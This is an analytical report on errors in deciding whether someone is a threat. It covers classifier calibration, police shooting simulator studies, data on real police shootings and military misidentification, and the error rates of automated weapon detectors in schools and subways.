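Some evidence has a likelihood ratio close to one and is therefore almost worthless. Before coalition aircraft bombed the Razzo family's homes in Mosul in September 2015, killing four people, drones watched the site for 95 minutes over three days. Haque recounts that the drones recorded unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles, and no women or children. In its report, the coalition treated this as a sign of "access control" by Islamic State. Haque objects that families open their gates too. If the footage was about as likely at a family home as at an enemy base, it should have barely changed the probability that the site was an enemy base, however long the drones watched.

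### Confidence scores and calibration

Many image classifiers produce a raw number for each label, then use a formula called softmax to turn these numbers into scores that add up to 100%. If the only labels are "rifle" and "tool", and their raw numbers are 5 and 2, softmax gives "rifle" a score of about 95%. If training had doubled every raw number, these two would be 10 and 4, and the score would be about 99.8%. The classifier would still pick the same label for every image and so make the same mistakes, but its scores would make it look much more reliable.

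Training can inflate a network's scores. Even after the network labels nearly all its training images correctly, larger raw outputs still reduce the penalty that training is meant to minimize. A limited list of labels can also lead to high scores. If the only labels are "rifle" and "tool", the network has to score an image of a crutch on those two, and it may give "rifle" a high score.

To measure calibration, testers group a system's identifications by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the percentage that are correct. Suppose a system makes 1,000 identifications. In one group of 600, its average confidence is 95%, but only 480 (80%) are correct, a gap of 15 percentage points. In the other 400, its average confidence is 70%, and 260 (65%) are correct, a gap of 5 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, or (0.6 ×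 15) + (0.4 × 5) = 11 points.

In this example, a commander who set a 91% threshold would be acting on identifications that were right only 80% of the time. He would have chosen to treat a mistaken attack as 10 times as bad as failing to attack a valid target, but the weapon would in effect apply a ratio of about 4 to 1.

Engineers can often correct overconfidence when conditions stay the same. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues tested modern image classifiers and found that many were badly overconfident. One simple remedy, temperature scaling, divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant chosen using a separate set of labelled images. For one 110-layer network, it cut the calibration error from about 17 percentage points to about 1 without changing which labels the network chose.

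A system can have low calibration error and still discriminate poorly. In the crowd described above, a program that gave everyone a 0.1% chance of being armed would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would have no sensitivity. Average calibration can also hide large errors for some groups. Of the identifications a system makes with 90% confidence, 90% might be correct overall, but only 60% when the person is carrying farm tools. Testers need to check calibration separately for scores near the firing threshold and for the kinds of people the weapon is likely to encounter.

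Calibration can also fail when the base rate changes. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on images in which half the people are armed. On those images, a score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that the person is armed. In a crowd where one person in 1,000 is armed, the same score means odds of 19 to 999, a probability of less than 2%. Engineers could correct the score if they knew the new base rate, but an army entering a town rarely knows what share of the people in the street are armed.

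Changes in appearance are harder to correct for. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods on images altered with blur, noise and other distortions. As the distortions became stronger, the classifiers generally became less accurate and their confidence scores less reliable. Temperature scaling worked well on the original images but much less well on the altered ones. Combining several separately trained networks worked better on the altered images, though calibration still got worse.

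A buyer may be unable to check for this problem. In Janssens and Middeldorp's imagined hailstorm case, the military asks to see the radar's research design only after buying the system, and the manufacturer refuses, citing trade secrets. They argue that a commander can't make up for the missed check during an attack, because nobody can review that much data in real time.

One safeguard is to have the weapon hold fire when its sensor data look unlike anything in its training set. But software has to score how unusual the data are, and that score needs a threshold too. The safeguard can also miss errors, because the software may misclassify a crutch photographed in good light as a rifle without scoring the image as unusual.

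## What simulators show about officers' and soldiers' decisions

Researchers can estimate a police officer's threshold for shooting only from behaviour. Real shootings are too rare and varied for this, so researchers show many officers the same armed and unarmed people and record which officers shoot. The tests range from photographs on a laptop to actors in a mock flat. Rates of wrongful shooting run from zero to more than 60%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers designed the tests.

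### How the tests work

The simplest test is a computer game. For *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll, Park and colleagues photographed 25 Black and 25 White men, each holding a gun in one picture and a wallet, phone or drinks can in another. The player sees one or more empty scenes, such as a car park, and then a man appears in the last one, holding an object that fills about 0.2% of the view. The player has 850 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Each session has 100 scored pictures, half of them showing an armed man.

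Players gain 10 points for shooting an armed man and lose 40 for sparing him. They gain 5 for sparing an unarmed man and lose 20 for shooting him. A miss therefore leaves a player 50 points worse off than the right decision would, and a false alarm 25 points worse off. By the cost formula in the previous section, a player maximizing their score would shoot whenever the chance of a gun passed one in three. For someone as accurate as the officers in the study, that means a criterion, c, of about −0.2. The officers' c was close to 0, so they were more reluctant to shoot than a score-maximizing player would be.

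In video simulators, participants fire a converted weapon instead of pressing buttons. For *Heart rate of fire*, Biggs, Jensen and Kelly (2024) used the US Marine Corps's standard trainer. The shooter stands 15 feet from a screen and fires a rifle that emits an infrared laser and recoils by compressed air. A camera records whether each shot hits a hostile person, a harmless one or nobody. The researchers timed the first shot from the moment a hostile person became a threat.

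Many police simulators also let an instructor switch the video to a different ending, depending on how the officer handles the suspect. This branching is useful for training, but it gives each officer a slightly different test. For *Modeling Police Officers' Deadly Force Decisions in an Immersive Shooting Simulator* (2025), Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues scripted eight encounters in advance and showed them to 659 Milwaukee officers. In one, a driver reaches into his glove box and pulls out either a gun or his registration. In another, a woman wants her boyfriend removed from her home, and he takes either a gun or her phone from his backpack.

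In *A Reasonable Officer*, Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2022) used live actors to test 122 Canadian officers, sending them one at a time to a mock flat where a man had reportedly been drinking in breach of his probation. A bystander opened the door and accused the man of an assault. The man then held a knife to his own throat and threatened to kill himself. Whatever the officer said, the man eventually threw the knife down, and soon drew a gun and started shooting. Once the officer had shot him, the bystander quickly pulled out a phone and pointed it, saying he was filming. The officers carried pistols that fired a laser and wore belts that gave them an electric shock if the gunman hit them. Two trainers independently scored each officer from video.

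*Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* (Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues, 2021) studied 24 American soldiers and Marines on a close-combat course. Each had to clear a building with a service rifle adapted to fire painful but non-lethal rounds. The building contained an armed attacker, an unarmed person behaving aggressively and an unarmed person behaving passively. The unarmed role players were told to obey any command.

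### What the expensive simulators measure

A laptop game tests only whether someone can spot a weapon quickly and hold fire when there isn't one. A military-grade simulator also tests aim and weapon handling, and role players can test whether an officer talks to people, takes cover or gives first aid.

The extra realism of a military-grade simulator may add little to the study of decisions to shoot. In *Measuring Lethal Force Performance in the Lab*, Blacker, Pettijohn and colleagues (2021) tested people on both a video game and a military-grade simulator, and found that performance on the two was correlated. Firearms experts shot more accurately than novices on the simulator, as did experienced gamers in the video game, but neither kind of experience reduced unintended casualties. Blacker and colleagues therefore treat aim and judgement as separate skills. They recommend the military simulator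 for experts or for measuring accuracy, and consider a video game good enough for studying decisions.

Police experience did seem to help in Correll's game. Officers were better than Denver residents at telling armed men from unarmed ones, with a d' of about 3.5 against about 3.2. The two studies tested different groups on different tasks, and experience may help more with finding a tiny object in under a second than with watching a suspect in a longer video.

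### How often people shoot the wrong person

*Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026) reviews 15 studies that tracked where people looked during these tests. The table includes results from three of the research teams it covers, led by Arne Nieuwenhuys, Joan Vickers and Julia Olma.

| Study | Participants | Test | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correll and colleagues | 237 officers, 127 civilians | Photographs, half showing a gun | 4.7% of all trials, including misses |
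| Olma's team | 45 experienced officers, 52 cadets | Video suspects | No wrongful shootings |
| Nieuwenhuys's team | 36 Dutch officers | Video suspects | 11.8% wrongful shootings; 18.3% under threat of pain |
| Biggs and colleagues, simulator | 18 adult volunteers | Videos, 78% with a hostile person | False alarm in 20.8% of don't-shoot runs |
| Baldwin and colleagues | 122 Canadian officers | Role players | 20.5% shot the bystander with the phone; 11.5% shot the suicidal man with the knife |
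| Biggs and colleagues, close combat | 24 soldiers and Marines | Role players | 25% shot the aggressive unarmed person; 8% shot the passive one |
| Vickers's team | 13 rookies, 11 elite officers | Suspect produces a phone | 61.5% of rookies and 18.2% of elite officers shot |

These percentages are not all directly comparable, because Correll's is a share of button presses and Baldwin's is a share of officers, each of whom met one bystander. In the Marine Corps simulator, a don't-shoot video could contain several harmless people, and across all the videos each additional harmless person nearly tripled the odds of a false alarm. That study's 18 volunteers came from the community around an air force base, so their results are weak evidence of how trained Marines would perform.

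That paper also contains a misprint. For videos with a hostile person, it reports a false-alarm rate of 20.28% but prints the fraction as 44/173, which is 25.4%. The correct fraction is almost certainly 44/217, because 173 is the number of runs without a false alarm, and only 217 makes the three types of video add up to the stated total of 410. The don't-shoot figure, 26 out of 125, is correct as printed. It is also the better measure of judgement, because don't-shoot videos contain no legitimate target. In a video with an attacker, a badly aimed shot at him can hit a harmless person and count as a false alarm.

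In Baldwin's scenario, 34 officers (27.9%) made at least one lethal-force error. Twenty shot only the bystander, nine shot only the man with the knife, and five shot both. Officers who shot the bystander had mistaken a phone for a weapon. Those who shot the man with the knife had identified the weapon correctly, but he was threatening only himself, so a better view of the knife would not have prevented those shootings.

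Someone had just shot at these officers when the phone appeared, and Baldwin and colleagues think that a hand coming quickly out of a pocket fitted the pattern of another attack. The 20.5% figure is therefore an estimate for an unusually misleading moment and would be a poor guide to how often officers shoot people holding phones.

### Disputed findings on race

Correll and colleagues found that when the man was Black, officers and civilians were quicker to shoot if he was armed and slower to press "don't shoot" if he was unarmed. The average gaps were only 8 to 16 milliseconds, but they appeared in all three groups the researchers tested. In the national sample of officers, the gaps were larger among those from bigger cities and from districts with more violent crime.

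Errors showed a different pattern. Denver residents set a lower criterion for Black men, meaning they were readier to shoot them. A national sample of officers showed no such difference. Denver officers fell in between, with a small difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .07), so the paper's summary that police officers showed no bias in their criterion slightly overstates the result. Converted back into error rates, the group averages imply that Denver officers would wrongly shoot about 4.1% of unarmed Black men and 4.0% of unarmed White men, compared with 7.0% and 5.6% for Denver residents.

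Other experiments have produced conflicting results on racial bias in shooting errors. Ashby Plant and Michelle Peruche showed officers faces with a gun or a harmless object superimposed. According to Correll and colleagues, officers wrongly shot Black men more often in the first 80 trials, but the bias was no longer significant in the last 80. James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, found the opposite bias in a realistic video simulator. Officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects.

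Participants may be overcorrecting. Li and Cui describe a 2025 experiment by Seitchik and Girgenti in which 106 participants showed the familiar bias against Black men during practice, then wrongly shot more unarmed White men in the trials that counted. People who guess that a test is about race can make an effort in the laboratory that they might not make on a dark street. This could also explain James and colleagues' result, though nobody has shown that it does.

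The Milwaukee study is the largest of these and suggests that the effect of race depends on how the suspect behaves. Officers were more likely to shoot an unarmed Black suspect than an unarmed White one when the suspect was not antagonistic, but race made no clear difference when he was swearing and arguing. When officers fired at calm, unarmed suspects, they fired an average of 2.4 shots at Black suspects and 1.6 at White ones.

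Pleskac and colleagues also fitted a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for shooting or holding back. The results suggested that the racial difference arose in how officers took in evidence about the object after it came into view, and that officers were not more inclined to shoot Black suspects from the start.

The researchers had not predicted this result. When they simulated 100 repeats of the study, the effect reappeared in 81, but the simulations started from the original estimates and so can't replace a real repeat. Another weakness is that the study used only one actor for each combination of encounter, race and behaviour. If one actor reached into his bag more abruptly than his counterpart, that could look like an effect of race. The researchers' analysis suggests that suspects' behaviour in particular encounters may explain part of the difference.

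The experiments provide stronger evidence for a racial difference in speed on button-press tests than for any general claim about wrongful shootings. They also leave out the effect of unequal stop rates. Simulators show officers equal numbers of Black and White suspects, but on duty, a group that police stop more often is exposed to more potential mistakes, even if officers judge everyone equally well.

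### Fear and expectation

Officers shoot more readily when they expect an attack. When Nieuwenhuys's team frightened officers with a cannon that fired plastic pellets at their legs, wrongful shootings rose from 11.8% to 18.3%. Officers fired wrongful shots after about 380 milliseconds and correct ones after about 461. Their eye movements were similar with and without the cannon. The team concluded that anxious officers looked no less carefully but started to fire because they expected a gun, before they had finished checking for one.

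Information from a dispatcher may create a similar expectation. Each Milwaukee encounter began with a dispatch message, such as a report of a shoplifter or of a man wanted for armed robbery. In Pleskac and colleagues' model, the encounter and the suspect changed how inclined officers already were to shoot when the object came into view. The researchers did not vary the message separately from the rest of the encounter, so the study can't show how much of that change came from the message.

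Suppose a dispatcher tells an officer that a man seems to have a gun, and the man then pulls out a phone. The officer can reasonably think a gun more likely because of the report, but how much more likely depends on how often such reports are true, which officers rarely know. The officer may also count the report twice, if it makes the phone look like a gun and the officer then takes that impression as confirmation of the report.

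### What training changes

Training officers to look at a suspect's hands makes them better at recognizing an attack. Heusler and Sutter gave 35 German police cadets a 90-minute course on where to look and what to watch for, while 25 others practised speed and precision. Before and after the training, the cadets used live ammunition and had to decide whether to shoot at a life-size video of a man who drew either a pistol or something harmless, such as a passport. Both groups began with 67–68% of decisions correct. Afterwards, the gaze-trained cadets got 96% right and the others 88%.

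The gaze course had a clear advantage only when the man was armed. After the course, no cadet failed to shoot an armed man, but about three of the 35 still shot an unarmed one. The two groups improved by similar amounts when the man was unarmed, perhaps because both had practised the test. A department that adopted the course because of its 96% score might therefore reduce failures to shoot armed people without protecting bystanders any better than ordinary firearms practice.

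Two other methods seem to help with identifying objects and holding fire. Li and Cui report that M. Hunter Martaindale gave students 20 minutes of practice at telling guns from harmless objects. The students then averaged 0.48 errors, compared with 1.34 for a control group, without deciding more slowly. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*, people who find it hard to stop an action they have begun are more likely to shoot simulated civilians, and practice at stopping can reduce those errors.

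Evidence that realistic practice reduces wrongful shootings is mixed. In the close-combat study, seven of the 24 participants shot at least one unarmed person before the course and none did so afterwards, while all still shot the armed attacker. But there was no control group, and the second drill used the same three roles, so participants may have learned the test. The paper also gives results for all 24, although it reports that one was too ill to take the second drill. Nieuwenhuys's team, which had a control group, gave officers three weeks of realistic exercises and found no significant reduction in wrongful shootings under threat.

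Officers with more training made more errors of one kind. Baldwin and colleagues ranked officers on eight levels of training, from basic courses to the tactical team. Overall scores rose from about 50% among the least trained to 74% among tactical officers, but the odds that an officer would shoot the suicidal man also rose, by an estimated 37% per level. The odds of shooting the bystander did not change significantly with training.

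One possible explanation is that tactical training teaches officers to treat a blade at close range as a deadly threat, which would be a change of criterion rather than a loss of skill. But the evidence is thin, because only 14 officers made this error and the plausible range for the increase ran from almost nothing to 88% per level.

### Do the scores predict conduct on duty?

Simulators contain far more violence than police work does. In the Marine Corps videos, 25 of 32 scenarios contained someone the participant was supposed to shoot. Biggs and colleagues chose that proportion to build a strong habit of firing, so that they could study failures to stop. The 122 officers in Baldwin's study had served for 11 years on average, but only five had ever been the main officer in a lethal-force encounter. People who expect a threat most of the time will set a lower criterion for firing, so their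 false-alarm rate in such a test is probably higher than it would be on an ordinary shift.

The lack of real danger could bias the results in either direction. Participants have less reason to fire early because they cannot die, but also less reason to hold back because they cannot kill anybody or go to prison. In the Marine Corps simulator, heart rates rose by only 13 beats a minute. Baldwin's scenario came closer to real conditions, with an average peak of 150 beats a minute, about the same as researchers had recorded when officers drew their guns during real arrests. Even so, Biggs, Ives and colleagues point out in *Immersion in shooting simulations following real-world combat experience* that simulations can't reproduce some kinds of threat, and that combat veterans may not take them seriously.

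Scripts also remove many of the choices that prevent shootings. An officer facing a screen can't move the encounter behind a car or wait for colleagues, and Baldwin's actor would have drawn his gun however patient the officer was. These tests measure the final decision in a situation the script has already set up, so an officer who would normally avoid such situations scores no better for it.

None of the main studies here compared officers' scores with their later conduct on duty, and there are reasons to doubt that a short test would predict it well. In Milwaukee, differences between officers accounted for only about 7% of the variation in decisions to shoot, compared with 19% for the scenario and 12% for the suspect. Aveni (2008), in *The MMRMA Deadly Force Project*, similarly found that officers' age, experience, assignment and gender had little to do with their apparent readiness to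 use deadly force. A score from a few dozen videos may therefore depend more on which videos an officer saw than on the officer. Baldwin and colleagues also cite studies in which officers hit with 14–38% of their shots in real shootings, compared with almost 90% in qualification tests on the range.

Checking the predictions directly would take a very large study. If Baldwin's officers are typical, about 40 of every 1,000 officers followed for 11 years would be the main officer in a lethal-force encounter. Only some of those encounters would involve a mistake, too few to tell whether the officers who made one had scored badly in the simulator.

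## Mistaken identity in real shootings and strikes

Unlike simulations, real shootings involve officers who might die and suspects who follow no script. One of the most detailed public records comes from Philadelphia, where Fachner and Carter analysed police shootings from 2007 to 2013. They counted 364 shootings involving 382 suspects. Of those suspects, 59 were unarmed, and in 29 cases an officer had mistaken a harmless object or movement for a weapon or an attack, which Fachner and Carter call a threat perception failure.

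### Sorting Philadelphia's shootings

A shooting counted if an officer, on or off duty, deliberately fired a gun in an incident involving another person, even if every bullet missed. Accidental shots counted only if they injured someone other than the officer. Including misses matters because the officer's decision to fire is the same whether or not the shot hits. Police gunfire killed 23% of the suspects and wounded 47%, while 30% were not injured, so counting only deaths would have left out about three-quarters of the suspects.

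| What the suspect had | Suspects |
|---|---|
| Gun | 213 |
| Vehicle used as a weapon | 33 |
| Knife or other sharp object | 31 |
| BB gun | 12 |
| Blunt object or officer's stun weapon | 12 |
| Nothing | 59 |
| Unknown | 22 |

In the 29 threat perception failures, the suspect might have been holding a phone or tugging at his waistband. Another 20 unarmed suspects were fighting officers, who often reported that the suspect had tried to take their gun. Six had toy guns, three were accomplices of armed suspects, and an officer shot one by accident.

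Threat perception failures account for 29 suspects, or 7.6%, but that figure depends on how suspects are categorized. Mistaking a BB gun for a pistol is much the same error as mistaking a toy for one, yet Fachner and Carter counted people with BB guns as armed and people with toys as unarmed. Adding both groups to the 29 gives 47 suspects, or 12.3%. The 22 unknown cases include some in which the suspect escaped and some in which an officer reported seeing a gun that nobody recovered. If all 22 were also misperceptions, the original 7.6% would rise to 13.4%.

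Even the highest of these figures covers only mistakes about weapons. If an officer correctly sees a gun but misjudges what its owner is about to do, the table lists that suspect as armed.

Overall, 18% of officers' shots hit their target, but the rate was above 50% when an officer fired only once. Hit rates measure aim rather than discrimination, but an officer who correctly identifies a target can still miss and hit someone else. Fachner and Carter also report five bystanders caught in crossfire, whom they excluded from their count of suspects.

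### What the race tables can support

Both the suspect's race and whether he was armed are known for 356 suspects.

| Suspects | Number | Unarmed | Threat perception failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 285 | 45 (15.8%) | 25 (8.8%) |
| Hispanic | 34 | 5 (14.7%) | 2 (5.9%) |
| White | 32 | 8 (25.0%) | 1 (3.1%) |
| Asian | 5 | 1 (20.0%) | 1 (20.0%) |

White suspects were more likely than Black suspects to be unarmed but less likely to be the subject of a threat perception failure, because six of the eight unarmed White suspects were in physical struggles with officers. Someone could therefore use the same table to argue for bias in either direction, depending on which column they cite.

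Only the difference in fights was statistically significant in Fachner and Carter's analysis, and they advise caution even about that. One mistake among 32 White suspects is consistent with an underlying rate from well under 1% to about 16%, a range that includes the 8.8% for Black suspects.

The figures by officers' race are also uncertain. When officers shot at Black suspects, threat perception failures made up 10 of 146 shootings by White officers (6.8%), 10 of 88 by Black officers (11.4%) and 3 of 18 by Hispanic officers (16.7%). These figures are not evidence that White officers were especially likely to misread Black suspects, but the counts are too small to show that Black or Hispanic officers did so more often.

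### People killed by American police in 2015

A national study had more cases but covered only deaths. In *A Bird's Eye View of Civilians Killed by Police in 2015*, Nix, Campbell and colleagues analysed 990 fatal shootings that Washington Post journalists had compiled from news reports, public records and other sources. Of the people killed, 93 (9.4%) were unarmed.

Philadelphia's unarmed share was 15.4%, but the two studies defined "unarmed" differently. The national study by Nix and colleagues counted 33 people with toy or replica guns as armed. Counting such people as unarmed, as the Philadelphia study did, would raise the national share to 12.7%. The national study also counted anyone who grabbed an officer's gun as armed.

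Nix and colleagues borrowed the term "threat perception failure" from the Philadelphia assessment but measured it indirectly, by whether the person was unarmed and whether he was attacking anyone. Both measures are imprecise, because an unarmed man may have been beating an officer, and the "not attacking" group included people who brandished knives or drove at someone. The results held when the researchers counted those people as attackers.

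Among those killed, 15% of Black people were unarmed (38 of 258), compared with 6% of White people (32 of 495). After adjusting for factors such as age, signs of mental illness and local crime, Nix and colleagues found that the odds of having been unarmed were more than twice as high for Black people. They read this as evidence of implicit bias, but the result was significant only at the loose threshold of p < .10. The model also left out 391 of the 990 cases because of missing data, though estimating the missing values statistically gave similar results. In the study's other measure, Black people were not significantly more likely than White people to have been killed while not attacking, but people from other minorities were.

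The researchers urged the government to collect data on all uses of force. Since 2019 the FBI has run a voluntary national collection that covers deaths, serious injuries and shots fired at or towards a person. It includes misses, which the Washington Post's data leave out, but not encounters in which an officer held fire.

### The missing denominator

All these percentages give the share of shootings that were mistaken. The chance that an officer will shoot a harmless person can't be calculated from records of shootings. The table shows why, using Philadelphia's figures without the 22 unknown cases and the 30 shootings of unarmed suspects that were not threat perception failures.

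| | Armed suspect | Harmless person |
|---|---|---|
| Officer fired | 301 | 29 |
| Officer held fire | Partly recorded | Not recorded |

The false-alarm rate is 29 divided by the number of people in the right-hand column, including all those who reached for a phone and were not hurt. The rate would be about 0.3% if officers had judged 10,000 such people over the seven years, or about 0.003% if they had judged a million. The shooting records are equally consistent with both rates.

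The "partly recorded" cell comes from the department's use-of-force database, which includes armed people whom officers subdued with stun weapons but omits anyone who dropped a weapon when told to. Because the cell covers armed people, it couldn't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate even if it were complete.

The total number of people the police deal with is a poor substitute, because most of them were never plausible candidates for being shot. Nix and colleagues cite a government estimate of more than 40 million people a year. Dividing the 93 unarmed deaths by 40 million gives about one in 430,000, which makes officers' judgement look far better than a test on ambiguous movements would. This figure also leaves out everyone whom officers wrongly shot at but did not kill.

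The missing cell can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose officers meet 10,000 harmless people from each of two groups and wrongly shoot five in each. They also shoot 95 armed attackers from the first group and 20 from the second. Mistakes make up 5% of shootings in the first group and 20% in the second, although a harmless person faces the same risk in both. Unequal shares of unarmed people among the dead may reflect bias, but may also reflect how often police meet armed people from each group.

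Trends in the share of police shootings that involve mistakes are hard to interpret, because the share rises when officers face fewer armed attackers, even if their judgment is unchanged. In Philadelphia, threat perception failures involved 15 of 275 suspects (5%) in 2007–2011 and 14 of 107 (13%) in 2012–2013. A fall in the number of armed attackers could not explain why the failures also rose from three a year to seven. Officers may have become less careful or met more people in ambiguous situations, or the rise may be partly chance.

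A machine's tester does not have this problem, because the tester knows how many harmless people were in the test. But a detector's false-alarm rate is not comparable to the share of police shootings that were mistaken, because a detector with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong in a large share of its alarms, as in the crowd example. Simulator error rates allow a fairer comparison, though they depend heavily on the script.

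Departments could supply some of the missing data by recording every time an officer points a gun at someone, what the officer thought the person had, and what the person actually had. These records would still omit people whom officers correctly judged harmless without drawing a gun.

### Misidentification in war

Military analysts distinguish two main ways an attack harms civilians. In collateral damage, the attackers strike a real enemy and also hit civilians nearby. In misidentification, they aim at civilians they believe to be the enemy, which corresponds to a false alarm.

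In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a lessons-learned division of the American Joint Staff, called misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. It often happened when troops perceived hostile intent and fired in self-defence. CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the US military, attributed about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused there to misidentification. Larry Lewis wrote both papers, so they do not independently confirm each other. Reliable counts began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war.

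CNA describes an attack in Kunar province in May 2011. Soldiers at an observation post had been attacked every day for a week when they saw people digging and moving rocks near a position the enemy had fired from before. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over his back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four others, all aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass with sickles and using their headscarves to carry it.

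In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a drone crew watched a convoy for about three and a half hours. Imagery analysts elsewhere correctly told the crew that there were children in it, but the American troops on the ground deciding whether to attack never learned this. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties.

Observers can also misread what they see, even after watching for a long time. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, describes a coalition strike in Raqqa, Syria, in December 2016 that killed at least seven civilians. The coalition had watched the building for six hours and wrongly concluded that the people were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests.

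Friendly fire is easier to count, because an army knows who its own soldiers are. According to CNA, friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties (17%) in the major combat phase in Iraq in 2003. Most of these came from one incident at Nasiriyah, where aircraft attacked a company of Marines after being told that no friendly forces were north of a bridge, and American fire killed at least ten. Without that incident the share would have been about 9%, so 17% is a poor forecast for another war.

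Five days later, near Basra, two American pilots saw orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was a panel marking friendly vehicles. A controller told them that no friendly forces were near. The pilots decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had expected to find, and attacked the convoy, killing a British soldier.

### Disagreement over the count

Estimates of how much civilian harm comes from misidentification also depend on who investigates. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, examined 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. According to Reason's *Will America's Military Reckon with the Reckless Murders*, the investigation found that the Pentagon blamed misidentification in only 4% of cases in its records,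 but that misidentification accounted for nearly a third of civilian deaths at the sites reporters visited.

The gap is smaller than it looks because the first figure is a share of cases and the second is a share of deaths, and a single mistaken strike can kill dozens of people. The reporters also visited only some of the sites. Still, Khan found that military reviewers had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. A reviewer who sees only the aerial video that misled the attackers may well repeat their mistake.

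*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes a harm rate, the number of strikes that harmed civilians divided by all strikes. In Democracy Now!'s *Damning New Report Shows US Airstrikes* (2017), Khan said that the coalition had admitted civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or 0.6%. Her team investigated about 103 strikes on the ground and found that one in five had killed civilians. The sample may not represent the whole campaign, but a roughly thirtyfold difference is too large to be due to chance.

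A harm rate uses the wrong denominator for measuring discrimination because it omits everyone whom analysts watched and correctly left alone. It also mixes misidentification with collateral damage. American troops at Iraqi checkpoints and in convoys caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. Calculating their false-alarm rate would also require a count of all the harmless drivers they let pass.

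The harm rate is still useful for checking whether new orders work. Lewis and Ilachinski report that after commanders in Afghanistan tightened their guidance, starting in 2009, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year and continued to fall. Harm per operation also fell where analysts could measure it. Human error in war therefore depends partly on the orders people receive, and an army's harm rate in one year may not apply to the next.

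### When every input agreed

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts a mistake he made while leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan's Khost mountains in August 2009. Three platoons had landed on a ridgeline in darkness, and his had been in a firefight for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire.

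They attacked the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision himself and took responsibility for it. He now uses the case to argue for keeping human judgement in lethal decisions, though he thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

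Three sources agreed, but together they may have provided little more evidence than one. The intercepts could have been right that an enemy was approaching without showing who was at that spot. They would also have led anyone watching the ridge to expect enemy fighters, and if the snipers and the machine-gunners were looking at the same figures, they could easily have made the same mistake. With other Rangers on the mountain, movement alone was weak evidence of an enemy. Knowing every friendly soldier's current position would probably have helped more than another sighting.

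## Error rates of automated threat detection

Software can now supply sightings like those Ramos relied on. Much of the public evidence about its mistakes comes from weapon detectors in schools and on public transport, where staff or police respond to alarms. These detectors are unarmed, but a false alarm from one has led police to point guns at children.

### From sensor to police response

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that looks for guns in video from a customer's existing cameras. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how it works in schools. The software searches the footage for objects that resemble firearms and estimates how likely each one is to be a threat. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, Omnilert's staff review the alert before sending it to school security staff, who decide whether to call the police.

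The camera limits what an automated system can detect. A gun inside a bag doesn't appear in the image, and a visible gun takes up fewer pixels the farther away it is. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees, a 20-centimetre pistol is about 33 pixels long at ten metres and about eight at 40 metres.

An object detector looks for patterns it learned from labelled images. It examines so many frames that even a tiny error rate matters. If 7,000 cameras each supply one frame a second for ten hours a day, the detector examines 252 million frames daily. Wrongly flagging one frame in a million would still produce about 250 false flags a day.

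The alarm threshold is the system's criterion. Human reviewers can then remove false alarms, but can also dismiss real guns. Suppose the camera gets a clear view of a gun in 60% of cases, the detector flags 90% of those, and two reviewers in sequence each forward 95% of the real guns they see. The system catches 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 49%, of all guns. Its maker could still truthfully advertise that the detector finds 90% of clearly visible guns.

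### Scanners in subways and schools

In the summer of 2024, New York police tested Evolv's walk-through scanners at 20 subway stations. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, 2,749 scans over 30 days produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives but no guns. The police reported a false-alarm rate of 4.29%, counting false alarms as a share of all scans. Only 12 of the 130 alarms, or about 9%, found anything, which is unsurprising when few of the people scanned carry weapons. The police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that passengers may carry, so the scanners may have found no prohibited weapons.

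The trial can't show how many weapons the scanners missed, since that would require searching people who set off no alarm. The scanners found no guns, but this doesn't show how well they detect them, because perhaps nobody carried one through. Riders could refuse to be scanned, and anyone with a gun had a good reason to do so. The police did not report how many refused. At the trial's false alarm rate, scanning a million riders would cause about 43,000 false alarms. City & State's *The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways* notes that the police published the figures two months after the trial ended, following several requests from its reporters.

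Later that year, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, brought a case against Evolv, alleging that it had deceptively advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another. School officials then raised the sensitivity setting, and the false-alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to Gizmodo. The new setting changed the criterion for an alarm but did not improve the scanner's ability to tell a knife from a water bottle.

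The FTC's complaint, as quoted by EFF, alleges that Evolv's scanners detect only metallic objects, which would explain why they reacted to laptops and binders. In 2023 Evolv added a more sensitive setting to catch more knives, but warned that it would still miss some, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. The proposed settlement barred the company from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy and let some schools cancel their contracts.

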